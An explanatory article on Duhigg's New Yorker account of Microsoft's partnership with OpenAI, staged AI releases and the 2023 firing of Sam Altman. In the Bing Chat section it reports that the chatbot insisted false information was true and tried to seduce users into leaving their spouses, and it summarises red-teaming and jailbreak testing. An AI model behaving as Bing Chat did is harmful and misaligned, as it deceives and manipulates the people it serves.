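# Charles Duhigg's New Yorker account of Microsoft, OpenAI and the November 2023 board crisis

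## The article and the events behind it

"The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" is a long article by the American journalist Charles Duhigg. *The New Yorker* published it online on 1 December 2023 and in its 11 December print issue. It examines how Microsoft worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, particularly in releasing AI products. It also covers the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and tried unsuccessfully to prevent his return.

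Most press coverage of the article focused on its account of the firing. The directors had told the public only that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, and had added very little in the two weeks since. Duhigg found someone familiar with the events who would say more, so his article became one of the first detailed accounts of the board's complaints against Altman. The description of the article below is based on published coverage that quotes or summarises it.

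### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, creating a commercial company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

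The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that a majority of the directors were independent and held no equity. On this description, their job was to advance the mission, so a director who thought the chief executive was bad for the mission had grounds to remove him even if doing so cost investors a lot of money.

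Microsoft had the most to lose. The article, as quoted in NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage*, puts the company's investment at "a reported thirteen billion dollars". GeekWire's count from later court filings supports that figure, with an initial $1 billion followed by more than $12 billion in later rounds. Some of this was credit for computing time rather than cash. People often described the investment as a minority stake, but when regulators began asking questions in late 2023, Microsoft said it owned no stake, though it stood to receive a large share of the profits. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board, so it had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

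OpenAI's board had six voting members. Three were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

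Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left OpenAI's board during 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so it had shrunk from nine directors to six. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The departures lowered that majority from five votes to four, which the three independent directors had once Sutskever sided with them.

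### 17 to 22 November

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Around noon in California the board announces that Altman is out. It makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chairman. Brockman quits the company within hours. |
| Saturday 18 November | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tells staff that the firing was not about malfeasance. Reports appear that the directors are discussing Altman's return. |
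| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices. The talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, formerly head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Some 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening, California time, the two sides reach a deal. |
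| Wednesday 22 November | Altman is chief executive again, under a new interim board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. |

When the board announced Altman's firing, it said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. This was unusually blunt. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) notes that departing chief executives normally get faint praise, silence, or a line about spending more time with the family. The directors had come close to publicly calling Altman dishonest, but they gave no example. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) called their statement "devoid of any details", and when Altman came back, The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI*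 still reported that the full story behind the firing was unknown.

Meanwhile OpenAI's own executives were ruling out explanations, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts. Lightcap told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". A day later Shear wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. He said its reasoning was "completely different" but did not explain it. Platformer judged that together these statements all but exonerated Altman.

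They probably should not have carried that much weight. Neither man had been on the board that made the decision. Shear arrived two days after it, and by Sunday Lightcap was one of the executives pressing for a new board, which gave him a reason to make the old one look confused. But nobody was offering a better explanation, so people came up with theories. A few days after the article came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the popular ones in *not consistently candid*. One was that D'Angelo had acted from a conflict of interest, another was that an incompetent board had staged a palace coup over a difference of opinion, and a third, apparently meant seriously, was that Toner was a communist. The possibility that the directors had meant what they wrote got little attention.

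Marcus overstated a little when he called Duhigg's article the "first direct insight" into the directors' thinking beyond their own statement. *The New York Times* had already reported that the quarrel centered on Altman's attempt to push Toner off the board, as Business Insider's *We now have more details on what the heck happened at OpenAI* pointed out when the article appeared. Duhigg added detail about how Altman had supposedly gone about it. Marcus was also not a neutral reader, since he had come to think the board had a legitimate case and welcomed the article as support for it.

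### How the article came about

Duhigg, an investigative reporter who mostly covers business, did not set out to write about a boardroom fight. His publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Charles Duhigg*, lists a Pulitzer Prize, a George Polk award, a degree from Harvard Business School and popular books such as *The Power of Habit*. At *The New York Times* he had written about working conditions in the Chinese factories that make iPads. His earlier pieces for *The New Yorker* include one on Amazon and one arguing that venture capitalists were deforming capitalism, so he had no particular record of being gentle with large technology firms or their backers.

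Business Insider reports that Duhigg had spent the previous six months on a story about Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mira Murati, who held the same post at OpenAI. NextDraft adds that he was "wrapping up" when the board fired Altman. The published version opens with the firing, so he evidently recast a nearly finished piece around it. He had two weeks to do this from the firing, and nine days from Altman's return.

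The two halves of the article therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Duhigg reported for months on how Microsoft and OpenAI built and released products, under calm conditions and with the cooperation of at least some of the people involved. He must have gathered most of the material on the firing in days, while the participants were still angry and, in some cases, still negotiating or worried about legal consequences. Errors and one-sided accounts are more likely in the second half, though that is no reason to believe it is wrong.

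The history also shaped the article's perspective. It begins inside Microsoft, with an OpenAI executive warning by phone that the board will announce Altman's firing within twenty minutes, and it repeats the name some people at Microsoft gave to the following days, the "Turkey-Shoot Clusterfuck". Readers therefore first see the board's decision as something that happened to Microsoft. The published subheading, which Duhigg reproduces on his website, is written from the same perspective. In it, the companies "had honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely", and then OpenAI's board "exploded all their carefully laid plans".

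A good deal is already decided in those two sentences. "Honed" and "safely" are verdicts on the release protocol, and whether OpenAI's releases had been safe enough was a matter on which at least one director, Toner, had published criticism. The board appears only as the thing that went off. One could tell the same events the other way round, with a charity's directors concluding that they could no longer rely on what their chief executive told them, and a very large investor then helping to undo their decision. Neither version is false, and the facts in the article are compatible with both. (Editors often write a magazine's subheadings, so the wording may not be Duhigg's. He did choose to keep it.)

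The article's packaging blamed the board for the crisis, but the article also contained the most damaging material about Altman. Duhigg would have had little reason to print the board's case in such detail if he had been collecting only what suited that framing, so its inclusion counts somewhat in favour of the reporting.

Duhigg had spent half a year on a story about a partnership that worked. In 2024 it became public that Murati, one of the story's two central figures, had brought questions about Altman's management to the board before the firing. Her complaints were among those that helped break up OpenAI's leadership.

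### Who was talking

Scott spoke to Duhigg on the record, so readers know which company paid him and what he was in a position to see, and anyone who remembers things differently can contradict him in public. He witnessed Microsoft's own decisions first-hand. He is also a senior executive describing a strategy he helped to run, so one would expect him to call it sensible. He is no better placed than any other outsider to know what passed between Altman and the directors.

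Duhigg relied on unnamed people for his account of Altman's dealings with the directors. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* attributes this account to a source familiar with the events. That description could fit a director, but it could equally fit a lawyer, an adviser or a friend who heard about the events afterwards. One of the four directors who voted for the firing would have close to first-hand knowledge and a strong motive to justify the vote. A source further from the events would know less, but might also have less reason to defend the decision.

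Marcus relied on the magazine's reputation, writing that *The New Yorker* is "famous for its fact-checking" and so the story was "presumably legit". Fact-checkers can call an anonymous source back, confirm that the person had access, and put the claims to the other side. But they cannot easily find out what Altman said to one director with nobody else present, and the account of the firing depends on conversations of that kind. An anonymous claim in a carefully checked magazine shows that somebody with access was telling this story in late November 2023, but showing that the story is true takes documents or witnesses willing to give their names.

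Several unnamed people at Microsoft called the board's decision "mind-bogglingly stupid", according to Lokmat Times' *How OpenAI fired Sam Altman while blindsiding Satya Nadella* (2023), which carried an Indian news agency's summary of the article. The remark is decent evidence of the mood at Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the firing with almost no notice. It doesn't help readers judge whether the directors were right about Altman, because the people who said it did not know the directors' reasons.

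Attributions can also change when outlets retell a story. The Decoder ends its summary with a remark about Altman, "now he's on notice that people are watching", which it attributes to Toner. Nothing else confirms that she said it, so the remark is too uncertain to support any conclusion. The same caution applies to other lines known only from summaries.

### Musk v. Altman

For about two years, the public had to rely mostly on journalism of this kind. Most of the documents and sworn testimony released since then come from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. Musk helped to found OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then took the case to a federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and others had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which he had given the organisation about $44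 million, and had pursued profit instead.

Although the case was not directly about the firing, each side in an American civil suit can demand the other's internal records and question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions, and much of what the lawyers collected became part of the public file. GeekWire describes emails, messages, slide decks, reports and deposition transcripts that outsiders had not seen before. Sutskever's testimony is the most useful of these for the history of the firing. He was one of the four directors who voted against Altman, and he answered questions in his own name.

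The emails and testimony are better evidence than an unnamed source, but they have their own defects. An email from 2023 shows what its author wrote before anyone knew how things would turn out. Lawyers, however, chose which emails to file, and Musk's side chose some of the exhibits. Musk owned a competing AI company by then and was trying to show that OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted, so documents unflattering to Altman were more likely to become public than flattering ones. The witnesses could be punished for lying, but they were recalling old quarrels in which they had taken sides.

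Readers have also tended to see it as confirming what they already believed. In his commentary *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi wrote that Sutskever's testimony reinforced his own long-held view that Altman has "a rather severe" problem with lying and manipulation. He added that he would still not want to swap Altman for a generic replacement.

The trial opened in the last week of April 2026, and Musk and Nadella were among the witnesses. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the legal deadline, known as the statute of limitations. The jury did not decide whether his accusations were true. Those accusations concerned promises made to Musk and to a charity years earlier, so even a ruling on them would not have required the jurors to decide why four directors fired Altman in November 2023.

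## Microsoft, Copilot and releasing AI in stages, 2016 to autumn 2023

Most outlets that covered the article focused on the firing and skipped the longer part about Microsoft. One exception was a December 2023 public radio piece carried by Michigan Public (2023), in which a journalist recommended what was almost certainly Duhigg's article to a friend who wanted to know what AI was changing now. The journalist described it as a story about Microsoft adding AI to software that millions of people already used.

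Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott ran that effort. TIME credits Scott with spearheading Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, and Altman called him "most of the reason" OpenAI had wanted Microsoft as a partner. In Semafor's *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, Scott said that fear makes people "super cautious" when a very big project needs the opposite. He was talking about training larger models, whose abilities can appear and vanish unpredictably, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a view on safety reviews.

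When discussing safety, Scott tended to bring up Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had taught it to post racist abuse. On a podcast in February 2023, he called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI, Fortune (2023) reports. He said Microsoft was sure the technology mattered, so it had to learn how to avoid repeating that kind of mistake.

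### How Microsoft came to back OpenAI

Emails filed in Musk v. Altman make the start of the partnership look much less far-sighted than its later success suggests. GeekWire traces the partnership to 2016, when Microsoft won OpenAI from Amazon as a customer for Azure, its cloud computing service, by offering $50 million of computing over three years. A year later, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made this "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

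Scott was among the doubters in early 2018. He complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supply of the chips used to train AI and nothing more. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. The risk Scott saw in walking away was mostly to Azure's reputation, since OpenAI was gaining credibility quickly and might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". That March, on learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open research effort so that it could turn into a closed, for-profit one. (Musk went to court six years later with much the same complaint.)

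By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. He explained in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Gates was unconvinced. Nadella later testified that Gates had been clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott went ahead because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

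Fear of Google and faith in language models could both have been motives. The email is slightly better evidence of motive than testimony given years later, though Scott was trying to persuade Gates, and a frightening competitor was a good argument for that.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. A cap on investors' profits was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission, but Hood wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic. The agreement also required a majority of investors, weighted by how much they had put in, to approve any merger, dissolution or change of structure. Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, so it could block any of these changes, although it could not vote on who ran OpenAI.

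Commercial pressure on OpenAI grew as the investments got larger. Mira Murati testified that, according to notes she wrote in 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. These details are good evidence of what Altman told his staff but weaker evidence of what Microsoft had demanded.

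Nadella was worried about the opposite danger, that OpenAI would do too well. IBM had picked Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. In an April 2022 email, disclosed during his testimony at the trial, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams were left short of computing power. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

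A partnership with mixed motives can still release products carefully. But by 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI both had strong reasons to ship early, and any safety procedure they agreed on had to work despite that pressure.

### Iterative deployment

The method they settled on is called iterative deployment. A developer tests a system internally, then gives it to a limited group of outsiders. The developer collects the failures they run into, changes the model or the product around it, tests again, and opens the next version to more people. This is meant to expose the worst faults before most users get the system.

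GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as someone types, was an early example of releasing AI in stages. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, released it in June 2021 as a preview for a limited number of programmers. Copilot sometimes reproduced other people's published code word for word, so GitHub added a setting to block suggestions that matched public code. In June 2022, it opened the tool to programmers generally. Programming is a fairly low-risk place to start because the user can read a suggestion, run it and discard it.

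Microsoft then turned to its office software. About a month after ChatGPT came out, a team showed Nadella features it had built on OpenAI's models, such as a button in Word that turned an outline into a rough draft. According to the journalists Austin Carr and Dina Bass, whom the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, Nadella thought something was missing, did not want the tools buried in separate menus, and set "aggressive deadlines". Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023, tried it with a small group of business customers and then with several hundred, and began selling it to large companies on 1 November, sixteen days before the board fired Altman. During the trials, Jones (2023) reported in *The pandemic completely disrupted work habits* that the company hoped workers who had changed their habits during the pandemic would do so again for Copilot.

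Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, put the method under more strain. Microsoft described the process in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which it prepared for the British government's AI summit that autumn. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI first "red-teamed" the underlying model, attacking it on purpose to find out how it failed. Microsoft then red-teamed the chatbot itself, both with people posing as attackers and with people using it innocently. It built partly automated tests for harmful answers, answers unsupported by a source, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. It reran those tests whenever the product or its safeguards changed. The safeguards included content filters, links to sources, standing instructions to the model, and a limit on exchanges per conversation.

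Nadella launched the preview on 7 February with the words "A race starts today". Within days, users who had long conversations with the chatbot were getting strange replies. It insisted that false information was true, and Fortune (2023) mentions that it tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and opened the chatbot to more people in March.

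That can be called a success, since a limited group found a fault, the company responded quickly, and most people got the tamer version. But the five-turn limit only stopped users from reaching the point where the model misbehaved, and left the model as it was. Microsoft also didn't confirm until mid-March that Bing had been running for five weeks on GPT-4, OpenAI's new and much stronger model, so people in the preview had been using a model that hadn't been announced.

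The success story has a more awkward problem. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in public in November 2022, about three months before Nadella went on stage, and that similar faults had shown up then. Releasing in stages helps only if somebody acts on the faults found in the small release before starting the larger one.

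Microsoft justified releasing AI in stages by pointing to the limits of laboratory testing. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark to criticise it, but Mehdi has a point. A language model can answer the same prompt safely many times and then fail, so finding rare faults takes a great many attempts, and the public will try things that no test team would think of. Microsoft did not propose to skip laboratory testing, and its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central team that reviews products before, during and after launch.

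Critics objected to using the public as testers and to the effect on competitors. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, ChatGPT's release probably pushed others to deploy, and Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the competition "a race to the bottom". Helen Toner had made a related criticism in a paper that contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's account of the paper, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar.

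Releasing in stages does very little about this second problem. A small preview limits how many people use a faulty product, but rivals can react just as strongly to the announcement when only a few thousand people have access. If a competitor decides to hurry, the company can't undo that by fixing its own chatbot later. How much the argument should count against OpenAI depends on whether Google and others would have released their systems soon anyway, which nobody can know. But Nadella could not easily deny that there was a race, because he had announced one himself.

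### The joint safety board

The joint safety board was supposed to approve a powerful new model before its first users got access. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before someone built it into a product. Teams from the companies gave the board written evidence on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through them. After the board's review, Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product.

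The protocol in the article's subheading did exist, and on paper it was more thorough than anything the law required in 2023. But it was voluntary, so no regulator would notice if an executive bypassed it, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had to rely largely on Altman to find out. The claim that the companies had "honed" it is harder to accept because of three accounts that became public after the article appeared.

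The earliest claim concerns what Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, he said the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey worked from insider accounts, and Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, is an interested party. Altman could also have made an honest mistake, such as taking pending approvals for finished ones. Still, the safety board worked from written submissions, so documents could confirm or refute the claim, which makes it risky to invent. The summary gives no reply from Altman.

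The dispute over India took longer to settle. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a complaint by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said he was told that Microsoft had begun testing a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

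Microsoft denied this. Frank Shaw, a spokesperson, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what the company had told the British government eight months earlier, when it presented GPT-4 as a model covered by the joint board's process. Perhaps the committee had changed its name or membership in between. In February 2023 Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish what Microsoft was testing there two years later.

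Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft has since confirmed, despite the earlier denial, that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for artificial general intelligence, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the test happened before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). This is now the best supported of the three accounts, and it was Microsoft that broke the protocol.

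It is less clear whether Altman knew about the test. Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which he had not mentioned it, and Hagey's account counts this among the things he failed to tell the directors. But according to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, and its leadership did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership. If so, Altman may have had nothing to disclose at that meeting, and the failure was that a partner could test an unreleased model on the public without the chief executive knowing.

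Murati's account, given under oath, concerns a later model. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip review by a safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Altman was speaking to her, so she is a far better source for the conversation than an unnamed insider. But she can only infer whether he knew the statement was false, and she now runs a competing AI company. Harrison Dupré reports no answer from Altman on this point and does not establish whether OpenAI released the model without a review.

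OpenAI's and Altman's public replies on safety have mostly been general. In 2024 a spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2026, as Tech Brew quotes him, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". That may fairly describe a disagreement over how much caution is sensible, but it does not address whether he told people that approvals existed when they did not.

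The partnership has loosened since then. A deal that closed in October 2025 gave Microsoft 27% of OpenAI and rights to its technology through 2032. Six days after the deal closed, GeekWire reports, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, whose cloud it had left for Microsoft's in 2016. A 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI offer its products on any cloud.

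## Helen Toner's paper and the reported reasons for the firing

The quarrel at the centre of Duhigg's account began with *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper Toner co-wrote. Her employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published it in October 2023. Most of the paper concerns governments, but OpenAI comes up in a case study on how companies release language models.

### *Decoding Intentions*

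Toner and her co-authors start from a problem in international relations. A government may promise to use military AI responsibly, but its rivals cannot be sure the promise is sincere, and if they guess wrong they may escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. The paper's remedy is costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or breaks its word. The paper describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost.

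| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On retreating from a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a testing facility |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset the cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

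The advice is for policymakers. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, they should include such signals in their scenario planning and table-top exercises.

The passage that caused the trouble compares two companies' attempts to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had received it well, but that it did less for OpenAI's wider reputation because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had made competitors hurry, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its reviews. Toner and her co-authors thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

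By delaying Claude, Anthropic gave up possible revenue, which Toner and her co-authors counted as an installment cost. They wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

The paper was awkward for an OpenAI director to publish, but it was milder than some of the coverage suggested. Toner and her co-authors were judging how convincingly each company had signalled its intentions, not whose models were safer. They wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used widely, although The Decoder describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype.

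The comparison is also questionable because delaying a product is costly only if the company could have sold it sooner, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company held back a finished product or the product wasn't ready.

### Altman's talks with the directors

In Duhigg's account, as The Decoder summarises it, Altman confronted Toner over the paper. She apologised to the board, according to Creative Collaboration's *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman “was not consistently candid”* (2023), a repost of Ars Technica's coverage. Altman still began approaching directors one at a time to argue for her removal. When the directors compared notes, they found he had misrepresented some of their views to make them seem to support him.

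The four directors concluded that they could no longer trust Altman. They agreed to act quickly and without warning because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

Under the bylaws, removing Toner required four of the six votes, so Altman and Brockman needed support from two other directors. On 22 November the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that Altman's real aim was control of the board. Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors. Altman and Brockman would have had three of the remaining five votes if Sutskever had sided with them, but this potential gain doesn't establish that Altman intended to take control.

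The article's most serious accusation is that Altman played directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought". Duhigg attributed it to one unnamed person "familiar with the board's discussions". Altman's defence also comes from an unnamed source, though The Decoder attributes the word "ham-fisted" to Altman himself. Creative Collaboration attributes it to "a person familiar with Altman's perspective", who said Altman had clumsily handled the attempt to remove Toner but had not manipulated anyone. On this view, the talks were a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate", and some directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities.

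The speaker of the "on notice" remark remains unidentified. The Decoder attributed it to Toner, but that looks doubtful for a similar reason. Fortune (2023) treated her 7 December interview with *The Wall Street Journal* as the first time she had told her side, and even then she declined to discuss specifics. An on-the-record boast to Duhigg a week earlier would have been out of character.

The two sides' disagreement was narrower than their language suggests. Both accepted that Altman had tried to remove a director who had criticised his company. They disagreed about whether he had told directors false things about one another and, if so, whether he had done it deliberately.

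### How much the paper mattered

Other newspapers and magazines soon published their own accounts of the firing, and most gave the paper less importance. Two people familiar with the discussions told *Time* that Altman had falsely claimed to one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. This supports Duhigg's account, but they also said the episode had not prompted the decision to fire Altman. They saw it as one of several incidents that had convinced the four directors they could not supervise OpenAI under him.

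*The Washington Post* reported different complaints. A few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and described Altman as psychologically abusive. They said he set employees against each other, and several employees told the board they feared retaliation. According to the *Post*'s sources, these complaints led the directors to review his conduct and were a major factor in the firing.

Bloomberg's report has the most detail on the lobbying. Altman worried that a director's criticism would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Altman told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley rejected that description of her views. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

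Bloomberg's sources also said that, while negotiating his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had merely been clumsy, though people trying to get their jobs back sometimes apologise for things they don't think they did. The directors were wary because an apology for one incident might make it sound like the only reason for the firing.

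These reports agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They all relied on unnamed people close to the board's side, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet or to Duhigg.

Toner gave a similar account on the record in May 2024, in an interview on *The TED AI Show*. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the press had "way overplayed" her paper. She said the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman in late October, when he started lying to try to push her off the board.

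Her other examples vary in strength. She said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, including the disputed approvals for GPT-4, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The ChatGPT example may be the weakest, although it sounds the most damaging. OpenAI's staff expected a low-key release of a chatbot built on a model that outside developers had been using for months. Toner's own paper describes the launch similarly, so Altman could say he hadn't thought there was much to report. But Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief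 says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but she had no part in the vote to fire Altman.

Toner's timeline rules out the simplest explanation, that the board fired Altman for attacking her over a paper. His lobbying could still have been important evidence, because the directors could check what he had said about their opinions by asking one another. Most of the other complaints reached them second-hand, from employees describing what Altman had done to them.

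### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors had demanded an independent investigation, and OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

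This supports the article's general point that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. It does not establish whether they were right to, and the summary contains no finding on whether he had lied to them about one another.

In 2024, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had overseen the review as members of the new board, answered Toner and McCauley in *The Economist*. They rejected the former directors' claims and cited the review's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing. Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board had never claimed they had. The directors had said that Altman was not candid, and the review was consistent with that.

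Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. In an interview published as *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the firm had delivered its findings only in oral briefings and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. The firm's reports on Enron and WorldCom had run to hundreds of pages. Altman told Farrow and Andrew Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi reports that a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

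### Sutskever's memos

Lawyers in Musk v. Altman questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and his answers changed the picture more than anything else has. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing. He had waited because most of the directors were friendly to Altman, and the departures of 2023 changed that. So one of the four votes against Altman had little to do with Toner's paper. (In early 2024 Sutskever's lawyer had denied that he approached the board about Altman at all.)

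The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for a memo about Altman. He wrote 52 pages, and he also sent them a separate memo about Brockman. He began the Altman memo by accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". His testimony confirms Duhigg's claim that the secrecy was deliberate.

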